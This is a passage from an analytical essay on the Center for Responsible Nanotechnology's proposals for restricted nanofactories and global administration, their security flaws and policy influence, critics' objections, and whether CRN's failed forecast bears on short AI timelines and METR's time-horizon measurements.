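3. The library allows her factory, and no other, to build prototypes while she tests them.
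4. Reviewers assess the wheelchair's safety, much as regulators assess products today. A toy from a simple kit might need only the automatic check.
5. The engineer sets a price or gives the design away. Governments specify where people may build it, and the library might also require a doctor's request.
6. The library adds the design to a global catalogue.
7. A customer orders a wheelchair. The library checks the payment and any restrictions, and the customer's factory verifies the signature and builds it.

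A product that needed a new molecular ability would get a much closer review, but Phoenix and Treder expected such products to be rare. They thought most decisions would have low stakes, because a mistake about one product, such as a wheelchair, would not release an unrestricted factory.

### Why the factories had to be common

CRN wanted legal factories to be common partly because scarcity would create a black market. Phoenix and Treder also thought that once one project had succeeded, a second, independent project would be much easier and more dangerous. They expected wide distribution to remove much of the reason to start a second project.

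Phoenix (2002), in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, had already argued that smuggling would be impossible to prevent, since a small nanofactory could build a larger one and the larger one could build thousands. He wanted legal factories to be as capable as possible. He also wanted free designs to carry little or no tax or royalty, because every extra charge would help the black market.

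This argument works well for ordinary customers, since somebody who can make a free wheelchair at home has little reason to buy a smuggled factory. It is much weaker for people who want forbidden products. A terrorist group would have no use for the approved goods, but the plan would still give it a factory to experiment on.

### Three systems of ethics

Phoenix did not think a single organization could run all this. He took the idea from Jane Jacobs, a writer on cities and economies, whose book *Systems of Survival* contrasts the ethics of people who guard things with those of people who trade. In *Three Systems Of Ethics For Diverse Applications* (2002), Phoenix added a third system for things that cost almost nothing to copy, such as software.

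| System | Where it fits | Typical rules | Job in the nanofactory plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | One side's gain is the other's loss, as in defending land | Be loyal and obedient, use force, avoid trading, deceive when the task requires it | Regulate factories and stop dangerous uses |
| Commercial | Both sides gain, as in trade | Be honest and efficient, keep contracts, avoid force | Pay for development and sell products |
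| Information | Copying is nearly free, so everyone can gain | Publish everything, cooperate, give authors credit | Invent products and give them away |

The rules contradict each other. A soldier may have to deceive an enemy, but a shopkeeper who deceives customers loses them. A programmer who publishes everything would be a disaster in an army. Jacobs called organizations that mix the systems "monstrous moral hybrids". One of her examples was a police department that paid officers a bonus for each arrest, which led to many false arrests.

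Phoenix expected trouble if any of the three was missing. Without guardians, companies' fear of lawsuits might prevent disaster for a while, but eventually somebody would exploit a flaw. Without free designs, people would exchange pirated ones, and if guardians restricted trade too much, a black market would form. He therefore proposed a shared infrastructure, modelled on the Internet, that governments would regulate, companies would charge for and volunteers would improve.

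Phoenix's claim that one organization cannot follow several systems is too strong. As models for product regulation, he named the US Food and Drug Administration and Underwriters Laboratories, a private organization that tests products for safety. Underwriters Laboratories charges manufacturers for this testing, so it combines guarding with trade, yet Phoenix considered it worth copying. His narrower warning that people who enforce rules should not profit from breaking or misusing them is sound.

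### A global administration and a single program

Treder presented the three systems at an academic conference in Darmstadt, Germany, in October 2003, and called for an international body to oversee molecular manufacturing. "We don't need it today," he said in the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), but he thought creating it might take as long as twenty years. In KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), he called a proper design "extremely difficult to accomplish" and expected implementing it to be even harder.

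If the technology arrived within fifteen years, as Treder thought it could, a body that took twenty years to build would be at least five years late. He proposed no temporary arrangement to cover the gap.

CRN also wanted only one program, an international one, to develop the technology. In *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology*, Treder (2003) defended this by distinguishing two forms of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before science is certain about it. The strict form forbids actions that might be dangerous, while the active form requires people to look for the least risky workable alternative and take responsibility for its risks.

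Treder rejected the strict form because it ignores the risks of doing nothing. Some serious problems might have no other solution, less responsible people might develop the technology instead, and the world might not understand it well enough to respond to its misuse. He judged that the safest course under the active form was a single development program followed by widespread but restricted use. He promised that CRN would publicize any safer plan that seemed workable, and would publicly retract its own if someone found a fundamental flaw in it.

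He made the strict form easier to dismiss than it should have been. One of his examples was Mae-Wan Ho, a critic of genetically modified crops, who wanted developers to prove their technology safe beyond reasonable doubt. That standard is demanding, but it allows research into whether the technology is safe. The active form has a different weakness because it does not identify the least risky plan. Phoenix pursued much the same goal in 2014 and chose open work by hobbyists over a guarded program.

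A single program is also hard to reconcile with preventing a monopoly on the technology, an aim Treder repeated in 2006. The program would itself be a monopoly, so the outcome would depend on which governments shared control of it and on what terms. CRN's 2003 proposals did not settle those terms.

### How secure the factory would be

One broken factory could defeat the whole scheme. Phoenix and Treder acknowledged that anyone who got round the restrictions could build an unrestricted factory and "distribute copies of it". Suppose a billion homes had factories and each factory had a one-in-a-billion chance of being broken in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one being broken that year would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000, or about 63%. To reduce this to 1%, the chance for each factory would have to be about one in 100 billion. In practice the failures would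 not be independent, because a flaw in one factory would probably exist in every other factory of the same model.

The police would have some chance of containing a break in the restrictions. By Phoenix's energy estimates, building one 8 kg factory takes about 2,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American household uses in ten weeks. A gang making thousands of factories would find it hard to hide the electricity use, but it could hide a few factories, which might be enough to make weapons. The Foresight Institute thought it wise to assume that somebody would eventually escape regulation and build new weapons, and hoped to have defences by then.

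Phoenix and Treder wrote that the control structure could apparently be made "virtually unbreakable". They cited the cryptography in smart cards and mobile phones, and copy protection for digital media, which they expected soon. Programmers had already defeated the copy protection on DVDs in 1999, four years before CRN revised its paper. Phoenix and Treder did not describe likely attackers, estimate what an attack would cost or explain how a factory would detect someone opening it. Cryptography can prove that a design came from the library, but the factory's owner could still tamper with the part that checks the proof.

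The library would be an even better target than a factory. Anyone who stole its secret key, or bribed an official who could use it, could make every factory in the world accept a forbidden design. Whoever controlled the power to shut factories down could also cripple a country that had come to rely on them. If an earthquake cut the network, the factories in the area would permanently disable themselves just when people needed emergency supplies, which Phoenix and Treder had listed among the technology's benefits. Engineers could delay the shutdown by a few days, but that would give a thief the same few days to work on a stolen factory.

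The limit on block size is one of the plan's better ideas, because it lets people invent things without giving them molecular tools. But it would not be enough by itself, because a scanning probe microscope can move single atoms even though it is vastly larger than a billion-atom block. Somebody might build most of such an instrument from approved blocks, add a metal tip from elsewhere, and use it to help a rival program build a nanofactory. Phoenix and Treder wanted careful control of any product that could manipulate molecules, so their approval software would have to detect such a product even when its designer had disguised it.

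Product approval would also have to prevent most weapons, because the block limit would not rule out something like a small armed aircraft, which needs no molecular machinery. Phoenix and Treder were more cautious about approval, admitting that it depended partly on human institutions.

### Who would run the library

The library would have to ban weapons, collect payments for commercial designs and distribute free ones. These are guardian, commercial and information tasks, and Phoenix had argued that no organization could do all three. He proposed that separate organizations share one infrastructure, as they do on the Internet. But the Internet has no central authority that approves every file and can disable every computer. Somebody would have to hold that power over the factories, and Phoenix did not explain who would appoint them, hear appeals against their decisions or remove them if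 they became corrupt.

In its April 2003 report, excerpted by KurzweilAI, CRN warned that attempts to control the risks "may lead to abusive restrictions". Phoenix thought that a nanotechnology police force would need broad powers to use force against people and property, and that it was crucial that the police be incorruptible. He relied largely on guardian rules, such as avoiding trade, to keep them honest. Those rules might discourage bribery, but they would do little to stop officials from using the library against political opponents.

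Governments would probably also want exemptions. Phoenix and Treder expected further regulation to protect the interests of existing military institutions. The main safeguard would not apply to an army with its own unrestricted factories, so the restricted factory offered little protection against the arms race that CRN feared most.

### Rival programs and Reynolds's alternatives

A single program would work only if all others were banned, but CRN rejected a worldwide ban partly because nobody could enforce it. Reynolds identified four problems with a ban that also apply to this plan. Regulators would struggle to define the forbidden research, researchers could easily hide it, and approvals would slow legitimate science. Worst of all, enforcement would have to be perfect, because stopping 99.999% of the work would still leave a few rogue states with a monopoly.

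He thought nanotechnology would be much harder to detect than nuclear weapons. Its main tools were computers and microscopes that laboratories often built themselves, and it needed no enrichment plant or rare fuel. Export controls would therefore help less than they had against nuclear programs.

CRN answered that cheap, legal factories would remove the motive for a rival program. Such factories might satisfy a company that wanted to make consumer goods, but not a government that wanted weapons outside the library of approved designs. This incentive also could not work before the first factory existed, because CRN would have nothing to distribute. Until then, the single program would depend on agreement and surveillance.

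Reynolds also rejected leaving the research to the military. He argued that secrecy would keep useful products from the public or put officials in charge of them, and would prevent people from gaining the safety experience that comes from civilian use. He cited the American law on atomic energy, under which a small company with no government contracts lost access to its own invention because the invention included a secret concept.

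Reynolds preferred modest regulation with plenty of civilian research, modelled on the regulation of genetic engineering. In 1974 leading scientists called for a pause in certain experiments. They met at Asilomar, California, the next year to draft safety guidelines, which became rules for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Many companies followed them voluntarily, and regulators relaxed them as experience showed that the early fears were exaggerated. For nanotechnology, Reynolds suggested adding licences for the riskiest work, professional ethics and built-in safety features such as encrypted instructions and a limit on how many generations of copies a machine could produce. He expected the built-in features to prevent accidents but only to help against deliberate abuse, a more realistic judgment than "virtually unbreakable".

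Reynolds's model also has a weakness. The early rules for genetic engineering dealt mainly with laboratory accidents, while he thought the real problem with nanotechnology was abuse. Professional ethics can influence a few thousand researchers, but they would have little effect on millions of people with factories at home. His approach therefore suits the research stage better than CRN's, which fits the period after factories become common.

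Reynolds's approach also needed more time than the Center's, because he wanted regulators to move in small steps and learn from experience. If Phoenix was right that a factory could follow the first fabricator within months, regulators would have almost no experience to learn from. If development took decades, as Phoenix's critics expected, Reynolds's approach would be safer, because regulators could correct their mistakes before a worldwide system made them permanent.

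### What the Center conceded in 2008

In his five-year review, Treder admitted doubts about the institutional half of the plan, specifically about top-down control and about having policy ready in time. He wrote that there were good arguments for "emergent networked solutions", which might even be necessary, but he did not describe any.

He conceded much less about the factory. He admitted that a system of restricted factories would be "anything but easy" to design and put into practice, but thought its basic concepts seemed sound. He also saw no reason to give up worldwide restrictions.

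These positions are hard to combine. Somebody has to decide which designs the restricted factory will accept, and a looser network would presumably have several such authorities. If each of them could sign designs for every factory, one careless authority could let a dangerous design into all of them.

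## What the Center's policy work achieved

No government created the global administration that Phoenix and Treder wanted, and nobody could test their restricted nanofactory because no nanofactory existed. CRN also had broader aims. In a press release that the Foresight Institute reposted, it promised to promote public awareness and education as well as "the crafting and implementation of effective policy". It pursued these aims mainly through a research agenda, talks to officials, essays and scenarios.

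### The Thirty Essential Studies

CRN's most systematic work was a list of research projects called "Thirty Essential Studies". The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology divided them into five groups:

1. Fundamental theory, such as whether mechanically guided chemistry could support a manufacturing technology at all.
2. Possible technological capabilities, such as how well machines made of diamond or of biological molecules might perform.
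3. Bootstrapping potential, such as how quickly the cost of developing a first factory would fall.
4. Product capabilities, such as what the products would cost and how fast engineers could design them.
5. Policy questions, such as how the technology would affect armies and how governments could limit its spread.

CRN wanted researchers to conduct the studies in parallel because its preliminary conclusions pointed to a crisis. If each study took six months, thirty in a row would take fifteen years, about as long as CRN expected to wait for the technology. But running them all at once meant paying for work on a nanofactory's military effects before anyone knew whether a nanofactory was possible. Doing the theoretical studies first might have delayed the rest by a year, but would have saved most of the money if they showed that a nanofactory was impossible.

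In June 2005, companies and environmental groups were calling for more research on the safety of nanoparticles. Treder (2005) supported them in *Does 10% = Halfway?* but wanted the thirty studies as well. He wrote that spending a tenth of governments' nanotechnology budgets on health and environmental risks would be "not even close" to enough. Even the thirty studies would be only a start, because governments would then have to make policy and design and create institutions. He thought the whole process could easily take twenty years.

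### Talks to two official bodies

On 11 December 2003, Phoenix appeared before the Science Advisory Board of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Treder's *CRN Makes Presentation to EPA* reported that the agency had invited Phoenix to join a panel of experts. According to KurzweilAI's *EPA board examines environmental impacts of nanotech* (2003), Phoenix told the board that nanotechnology could make cleaning up pollution much cheaper. In its report for the meeting, CRN also warned that tiny medical and surveillance devices would accumulate as "nano-litter", and that people would be tempted to use compact, powerful products as weapons.

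EPA's *Science Advisory Board Staff Office; Notification of a Workshop on Environmental Protection* (2003), which is probably the notice for this event, describes a one-day workshop to give the board an overview of emerging topics. The agency classed it as an administrative meeting, although KurzweilAI called Phoenix's remarks "testimony", which suggests a formal hearing. There is no record of the board acting on what Phoenix told it.

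Phoenix's presentation to the National Research Council's committee in February 2005 had a better chance of influencing policy, because Congress had asked for the committee's advice. In the published version, he recommended studying, among other topics, how small a mechanical part could be before heat or quantum effects made it useless, and how to design parts that would work reliably despite those effects.

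The committee also recommended research, but it emphasized laboratory demonstrations. Nothing shows that CRN influenced this advice. Congress had ordered the study more than a year before Phoenix spoke, and the committee focused on Drexler's calculations. GiveWell counted only four pages on molecular manufacturing in the published report.

### The task force and the eight scenarios

CRN formed its task force partly in response to a technical roadmap the Foresight Institute was preparing with Battelle, a large non-profit research company. Treder (2006) wrote in *Global Geoethical Implementation of Nanofactory Production* that CRN expected the roadmap to speed up development, making policy work more urgent. He planned to use the Delphi method, in which organizers question experts several times and show them the group's answers after each round. Jerome Glenn, who ran a long-standing futures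 research program called the Millennium Project, had agreed to help.

CRN badly needed a recorded range of expert opinion on its dates. A Delphi survey could have provided one, but no results seem to have been published. Instead, members of the task force wrote essays, including one by Robert Freitas arguing against a ban, and the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions* printed them in 2006. Each member could make a case without having to agree with the others, so the collection gave governments no joint recommendation to adopt.

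The 2007 scenario project involved more people. In its introduction to the series, the Center reported that it had gathered more than 50 people from six continents as potential collaborators. They worked for several months by teleconference, internet chat and shared documents. The working group list has thirty names, including Phoenix and Treder.

Nanowerk, a nanotechnology news site, published the openings of all eight stories. In one, a new American president takes office in 2009 and a secret military program overshadows her term. Another begins with hobbyists improving a 3D printer that can make most of its own parts. Others start with a dispute over Singapore's water supply or with global warming much worse than scientists had predicted.

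CRN thought the scenarios would be most useful if readers compared them, because a policy that works in one future may be dangerous in another. For instance, publishing every design openly might help the hobbyists but would also help a secret weapons program. Comparing scenarios is a sensible way to test a policy, but CRN left the comparison to its readers, and its introduction did not identify any policy that worked in all eight.

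The writers' only guideline was to expect nanofactories by 2022 at the latest. CRN called the technology a "critical uncertainty", a term scenario planners use for a development that is both important and hard to predict, but it described only how the technology would arrive as uncertain. A series built on that guideline could not show which policies would be worth having if nanofactories arrived much later or never.

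### "A Goal Postponed"

*A Goal Postponed*, the sixth of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's scenarios, broke the guideline. In it, the Center imagined its own forecast slipping because each partial success drew interest away from the nanofactory.

In the story, the company Zyvex announces in 2011 that it can build flat silicon structures with every atom in its intended place. Other developers quickly use the method for medical sensors and fast circuits. By 2012 researchers can reliably design three-dimensional shapes in DNA, and in 2017 they make precise DNA structures a tenth of a millimetre across, big enough to see. Most scientists now accept that molecular machines will someday build molecules, but find this goal uninteresting because machines costing as little as $10,000 can already make billion-atom structures in a week.

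The terms also change meaning. Officials at the National Nanotechnology Initiative begin to use "molecular nanotechnology" for any intricate molecular structure, and by 2011 "molecular manufacturing" is just as vague. People can therefore celebrate the success of molecular manufacturing even though nobody has built a nanofactory.

Meanwhile the Nanofactory Collaboration learns to add carbon atoms to diamond at chosen positions by 2012, but it cannot raise money. Each delay reduces interest, which causes more delays. The Collaboration makes its first small chunk of diamond in 2018. In 2022 it announces a complete blueprint for a factory whose products would cost $100 a kilogram, one ten-millionth of the $1,000 a milligram that established methods cost. Most people say they will believe it when they see it.

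CRN was right that money would be scarce, that DNA design would advance, and that researchers would prefer nearer-term goals. It was too optimistic about the laboratory work. The story dates the controlled building of diamond to 2012, but the real Collaboration's website still describes it as a goal.

In the story, the delay also has only one cause, which is that everyone else loses interest while the chemistry works and the Collaboration makes steady progress. For CRN, being late for that reason was a much more comfortable thought than being late because the reactions were unreliable. Even so, the story should have made Treder more cautious, but within about two months of the series' release he wrote that nanofactories would almost certainly exist by 2020–2025.

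### Government adoption

There is no record of any government adopting a CRN proposal. No official body is known to have commissioned the thirty studies, and no international organization oversees molecular manufacturing. Governments did not pay for much of the underlying research either. Adam Keiper wrote in *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (The New Atlantis, 2007) that no federal research money had gone to nanomachines. This slightly overstated the case, since NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts had funded one of CRN's design studies. But in 2015 GiveWell still found no focused research effort, and it had heard that academics who studied the ethics and law of nanotechnology did little work on molecular manufacturing.

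CRN claimed in its scenario introduction that the National Research Council had called for experiments "in support of molecular manufacturing". But according to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the purpose of the recommendation was "to better characterize the potential" of such systems. The committee wanted to find out what the approach could do and had not endorsed it.

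In 2008 Treder went further and claimed that the argument over feasibility was apparently won, though the committee had left it open. The British and American research programs that encouraged CRN also had little to do with its policy advice, because they offered money for research without the international controls that CRN wanted in place before the technology arrived.

### Better understanding

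CRN did more to improve understanding, and it helped move the discussion of dangers from grey goo to weapons. In a 2004 paper, Phoenix and Drexler argued that factories can be productive without free-moving machines that copy themselves. GiveWell's review cites both men for the view that other risks are more likely than grey goo and would probably come sooner.

Phoenix also described a technical difficulty in terms that a sceptic accepted. Richard Jones, a physicist who doubted much of Drexler's program, quoted Phoenix in *Quotations for the week*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines. Phoenix had written that nobody yet knew how hard it would be to design nanoscale devices that could bind almost any molecule. Jones replied, "I completely agree with this." The point was small, but it was something chemists could investigate.

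However, the main questions were still open in 2015, when GiveWell ended its review with ten questions for further investigation, including how much the technology would cost to develop, how soon it could arrive, and whether early signs of success would leave much time to prepare. CRN had asked for studies on much the same subjects by 2005. The resemblance suggests that CRN had chosen good questions and that hardly anyone had tried to answer them in ten years.

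Some of the scholars who cited CRN's founders also misunderstood them. A 2004 report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, which GiveWell quotes, cited the Phoenix and Drexler paper as evidence that Drexler had "retracted his position" on grey goo. The paper did say that such accidents were avoidable, but it also recommended prohibiting dangerous self-copying machines. That ban would be pointless if nobody could build them, and GiveWell found that both men still considered such machines physically possible.

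In *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, Khushf (2004) cited a 2003 work by Phoenix and Treder when he asked how to deal with "a collapse of the world economy" caused by unlimited production. CRN had listed economic disruption as one danger among several, and by then it was describing factories rather than the "assemblers" in Khushf's question. He also placed CRN among groups that "celebrate" molecular manufacturing and want to see it advanced. This description is partly right, since Treder wrote in 2006 that the need to have the technology "as soon and as safely as possible is great", but it leaves out how much CRN wrote about war.

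These two cases cannot show how accurately scholars usually cited CRN, but both omit a qualification that was important to its founders. The Royal Society left out the founders' view that grey goo was still possible, and Khushf described a possible economic disruption as an expected collapse.

### Usefulness if the technology comes later

Some of CRN's work would still be useful if nanofactories arrived in, say, 2060. A government could reuse many of the thirty questions, because it would still need to know what nanofactories could make and how quickly they could multiply. It could also reuse the method of testing a policy against several futures. The stories would be little help, because they depend on the politics and technology of 2008 to 2022.

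The idea of a restricted factory has also lasted. Drexler suggested to GiveWell that designers could limit nanofactories to a range of products that excludes weapons. Phoenix and Treder had proposed something similar in 2003, though Drexler may not have taken the idea from them. The security problems with restricted factories remain unsolved.

GiveWell thought much policy research might have limited impact without more agreement on whether and when the technology would arrive, and "might better be left until such consensus is established". This is a reasonable objection to detailed plans for institutions, but it applies much less to the first group of the thirty studies, which were meant to settle whether the technology was feasible. CRN's work would have lasted better if it had put more of its small resources into those studies.

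### People and ideas

The Open Philanthropy Project used CRN's ideas when it investigated molecular manufacturing as a possible global catastrophe. It based the work mainly on conversations with five people, including Phoenix. Nick Beckstead of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute interviewed him in August 2014, according to GiveWell's notes. The resulting review cites Phoenix on the danger of an arms race and the possibility that one country would forcibly stop another from gaining the technology. It also lists his 2008 chapter with Treder as a source.

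So CRN's arguments reached people deciding how to give away large sums, six years after the organization went quiet. But GiveWell called the review a "shallow overview". The review listed actions a donor might take, such as paying for a feasibility study, without recommending any.

Researchers who study extinction risks also still cite Phoenix. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could kill everyone, cites his paper with Drexler when it mentions molecular manufacturing as a possible danger. The citation is part of one sentence, and may be due as much to Drexler's fame as to Phoenix's work.

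Evidence that CRN trained people is much weaker. An online catalogue of teaching materials lists the Thirty Essential Studies, but that does not show that any teacher used them. Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, the best-known members of the task force, had established reputations before they joined it. Some of the thirty scenario writers may have learned a good deal from the workshops, but no one seems to have followed their careers.

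### Nordmann's objection

Some critics thought that work like CRN's did harm. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, made the most careful argument in *If and Then* (2007). He wrote mainly about proposals to enhance human beings, but he also used molecular manufacturing as an example and named CRN in a footnote.

He objected to a pattern of reasoning in which a writer starts with something that might happen, forgets that it was only a possibility, and ends with a consequence that needs attention now. In his example, people argue that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, then we need to prepare for global abundance and reorganize our economies.

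Nordmann thought this was harmful because "ethical concern is a scarce resource" and people should not devote it to incredible futures while real developments need attention. He contrasted it with global warming, where the public and politicians first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He also complained that enthusiasts confuse what the laws of nature allow with what engineers can build.

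Nordmann's example does not represent CRN very accurately. CRN's founders predicted nanofactories within about fifteen years, not 20 to 50, and were more worried about war than hopeful about abundance. But they did reason the way he described. In June 2005 Treder argued that people should start work at once because the technology might be only ten or fifteen years away. That is a fair argument if the chance of its arriving that soon is not tiny. Yet just before making it, he wrote about what must be done "by the time this technological capability arrives", as if its arrival were certain. The scenario introduction, published months after Nordmann's article, has the same fault, since it treats how the technology will arrive as uncertain but not whether it will.

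The remedy is to keep the claim conditional and give the condition a probability, as in the lead-time argument. CRN rarely stated a probability, so its readers could not tell how much attention the possibility deserved.

Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, later took a position between the two sides. He accepted speculation about future technologies as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on and do not treat it as applied ethics. By that standard, the scenarios were legitimate because CRN stated that they were not predictions. The call for a global administration was harder to justify because it was practical advice based on the same speculation.

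### Whether CRN drew attention from present problems

Phoenix answered the charge of distraction in *Time and Nanotech*, though he was responding to a different critic, the ethicist Chris MacDonald, who had written an essay in *The Scientist* about the ethics of nanotechnology. Phoenix agreed with almost all of the essay. He accepted that people should use ordinary ethical tools for near-term technologies and should not confuse those technologies with molecular manufacturing. But he denied that this was a reason to ignore molecular manufacturing, which he argued would have major effects and require planning well in advance.

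He was right that a society can study both. Treder had also supported more research on nanoparticles, so CRN was not asking anyone to neglect them, and it was too small to take much money from other work. Its reply is weaker on what deserves study. Phoenix wrote that "we can't rule out" a system able to make large products and perhaps copies of itself. Nordmann had no patience with this kind of argument, because there are far too many things nobody can rule out.

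CRN may have taken up more public attention than money. Khushf noted in 2004 that people associated with molecular manufacturing had testified before Congress and were often quoted in the press, although their area of research was marginal. He thought it would be unfortunate if the main debate became tied to work "on the periphery" of what scientists were doing. But Drexler, novels and films had attracted most of the attention to molecular manufacturing, and nobody has measured how much CRN added or whether it displaced concern about anything else.

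Jones reported in Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* that Nordmann also endorsed a call for an official academy to examine whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. CRN and the Foresight Institute had wanted such a study since 2003.

### Whether talk of catastrophe turned scientists away

Another charge is that warnings like CRN's made scientists more hostile to molecular manufacturing. Phoenix's own account gives this some support, since he blamed the opposition of nanotechnology's leaders on their fear of such talk. If he was right, an organization that talked mostly about danger could easily have increased that opposition. Nanowerk's *Ethical discussions concerning nanotechnology are often too futuristic* (2009) summarized a similar concern about nanotechnology in general from the philosophers Nordmann and Arie Rip, who argued that speculative debates can make new technologies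 look unnecessarily bad.

The timing does not fit well with CRN having caused the opposition. Phoenix dates the opposition to the mid-1990s, and Smalley published his objections in 2001, before CRN existed. Official opinion also became slightly more open while CRN was active. In 2004 the British academies placed fears of self-copying machines "in the realm of science fiction", but in 2006 the National Research Council recommended experiments. CRN may still have put off individual chemists who would otherwise have taken an interest, but no known survey or published statement by a scientist shows this.

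Even if the charge is true, the result was not obviously bad. Discouraging scientists would have slowed the technology, and by 2014 Phoenix himself thought slower development was safer.

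## Whether the failed forecast counts against short AI timelines

Some AI researchers and forecasters think that AI able to do most skilled mental work, or to automate AI research, is likely within a few years. This view, known as "short AI timelines", resembles CRN's position. CRN's founders, a small and sincere group, expected a self-copying technology within about a decade, warned of an arms race and asked governments to prepare immediately. Their dates were wrong. AI forecasters expect AI that helps to build better AI, and many also warn of a race. A sceptic can fairly ask why they deserve more belief than CRN did.

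A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, called the nanotechnology fears of the early 2000s the "false panic" most similar to fears about AI. Writing under the post *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech*, the commenter cited CRN's ten-year forecast, its talk of arms races and its plan for a single international program, but added that AI fears need not turn out the same way. Aeon's *Techno-pipe dreams* draws a looser parallel between the grey goo of the late 1990s and the superintelligent AI that people fear today.

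Calling CRN's warnings a "false panic" is too strong, because only the dates have been tested. Nobody knows whether nanofactories would cause an arms race, since none exist. But a comparison with short AI timelines depends on the dates.

### Garfinkel's argument and the replies

The most careful argument of this kind, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), reviews the forecasts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did as much as anyone to develop the case that AI could kill everybody. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular manufacturing would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to lead to human extinction by default. Garfinkel understood this fear to be a large part of the reason for founding what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute originally aimed to build a superintelligent AI before anyone could misuse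 nanotechnology. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

By 2022 Yudkowsky thought it virtually certain that AI would kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. He did not argue that advanced AI was far away, and he thought its risks deserved extremely serious attention. His conclusion is therefore much narrower than the sceptic's inference from CRN's failed forecast to AI timelines.

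One reply compared the 1999 forecast to a bad high-school essay. Garfinkel answered that few people that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, help found an organization, and devote years to the problem. Yudkowsky has disowned his early work, and several commenters debated whether that helps him. The forecast still belongs in his record, but a forecaster who understands an old mistake is less likely to repeat it.

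Another AI researcher objected that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for original thinkers. He argued that most people with clean records have never made a big claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought readers should correct for that and still take his general direction seriously. Garfinkel replied that a good source of ideas may still be a poor source of probabilities, and that it matters a lot whether the risk is 5% or 99%. The two men mostly disagreed about what people use forecasters for. Garfinkel's distinction also applies to CRN, which asked good questions but was poor at predicting dates.

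Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not done enough to support its main claim. He had called his examples "cherry-picked" from the start, and now said they were the first ones that came to mind and very plausibly a biased sample. He still thought the nanotechnology forecast was relevant because it was so similar to Yudkowsky's forecast about AI.

Richard Jones's *The slow road to digital matter* compares two forecasts that Ray Kurzweil made in 2005, the year he joined CRN's task force. Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology by about 2025 and superhuman AI by 2029. The nanotechnology forecast failed, but the AI forecast is still open, and even Jones, who is no enthusiast, thinks nobody can doubt that AI has made huge progress. Since Kurzweil made both forecasts in the same book, the difference must come largely from the technologies.

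### Working systems and money

CRN based its forecast on calculations. According to an answer under *Why won't nanotech kill us all?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, research on the nanofactory project stalled in about 2010 because the researchers, who were trying to place two carbon atoms on a carbon surface, could not reliably image diamond surfaces. The answer's writer had corresponded with the project's experimentalist. AI forecasters start from products that people use every day, so they disagree about how far the technology will improve rather than whether the basic machine can exist.

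The difference in money is just as large. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion of the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s*, an essay by a writer who studied nanotechnology, puts all spending by the US National Nanotechnology Initiative since 2001 at a little over $45 billion. The four companies planned to spend about sixteen times as much in one year, and hardly any of the Initiative's money went to molecular manufacturing. Some of the companies' data centres will serve customers who don't use AI, but that hardly narrows the gap. If AI falls short of the forecasts, it won't be for lack of a serious attempt.

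A sceptic can still reasonably answer that today's AI products could be very valuable without leading to AI that can replace researchers. The essay points out that ordinary nanotechnology succeeded enormously, in computer chips, television screens and the fat particles that carry mRNA vaccines, while the tiny machines of the public's imagination never appeared. That success brought nobody much closer to a nanofactory. Sales and investment cannot settle whether AI will replace researchers, so forecasters need some measure of progress towards that goal.

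### Measured trends in AI

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model itself may take more or less time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released nine months apart. METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months in its earlier work. (A correction in March 2026 lowered the recent values by up to 20%.) Doubling every 89 days means about seventeenfold growth a year, while doubling every seven months means a little over threefold. Later in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's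 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* both gave doubling times of about four months, or eightfold growth a year.

CRN had no comparable series of measurements for molecular manufacturing. Such a series would have tracked, for example, year by year how many atoms a machine could place without an error.

The measure has several limits:

- **The tasks ran out.** In May 2026, on the page METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours.
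- **Equal multiples are not equally hard.** Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
- **The human times are uncertain.** ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in them would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.
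- **Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check.** Companies can train AI on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm.

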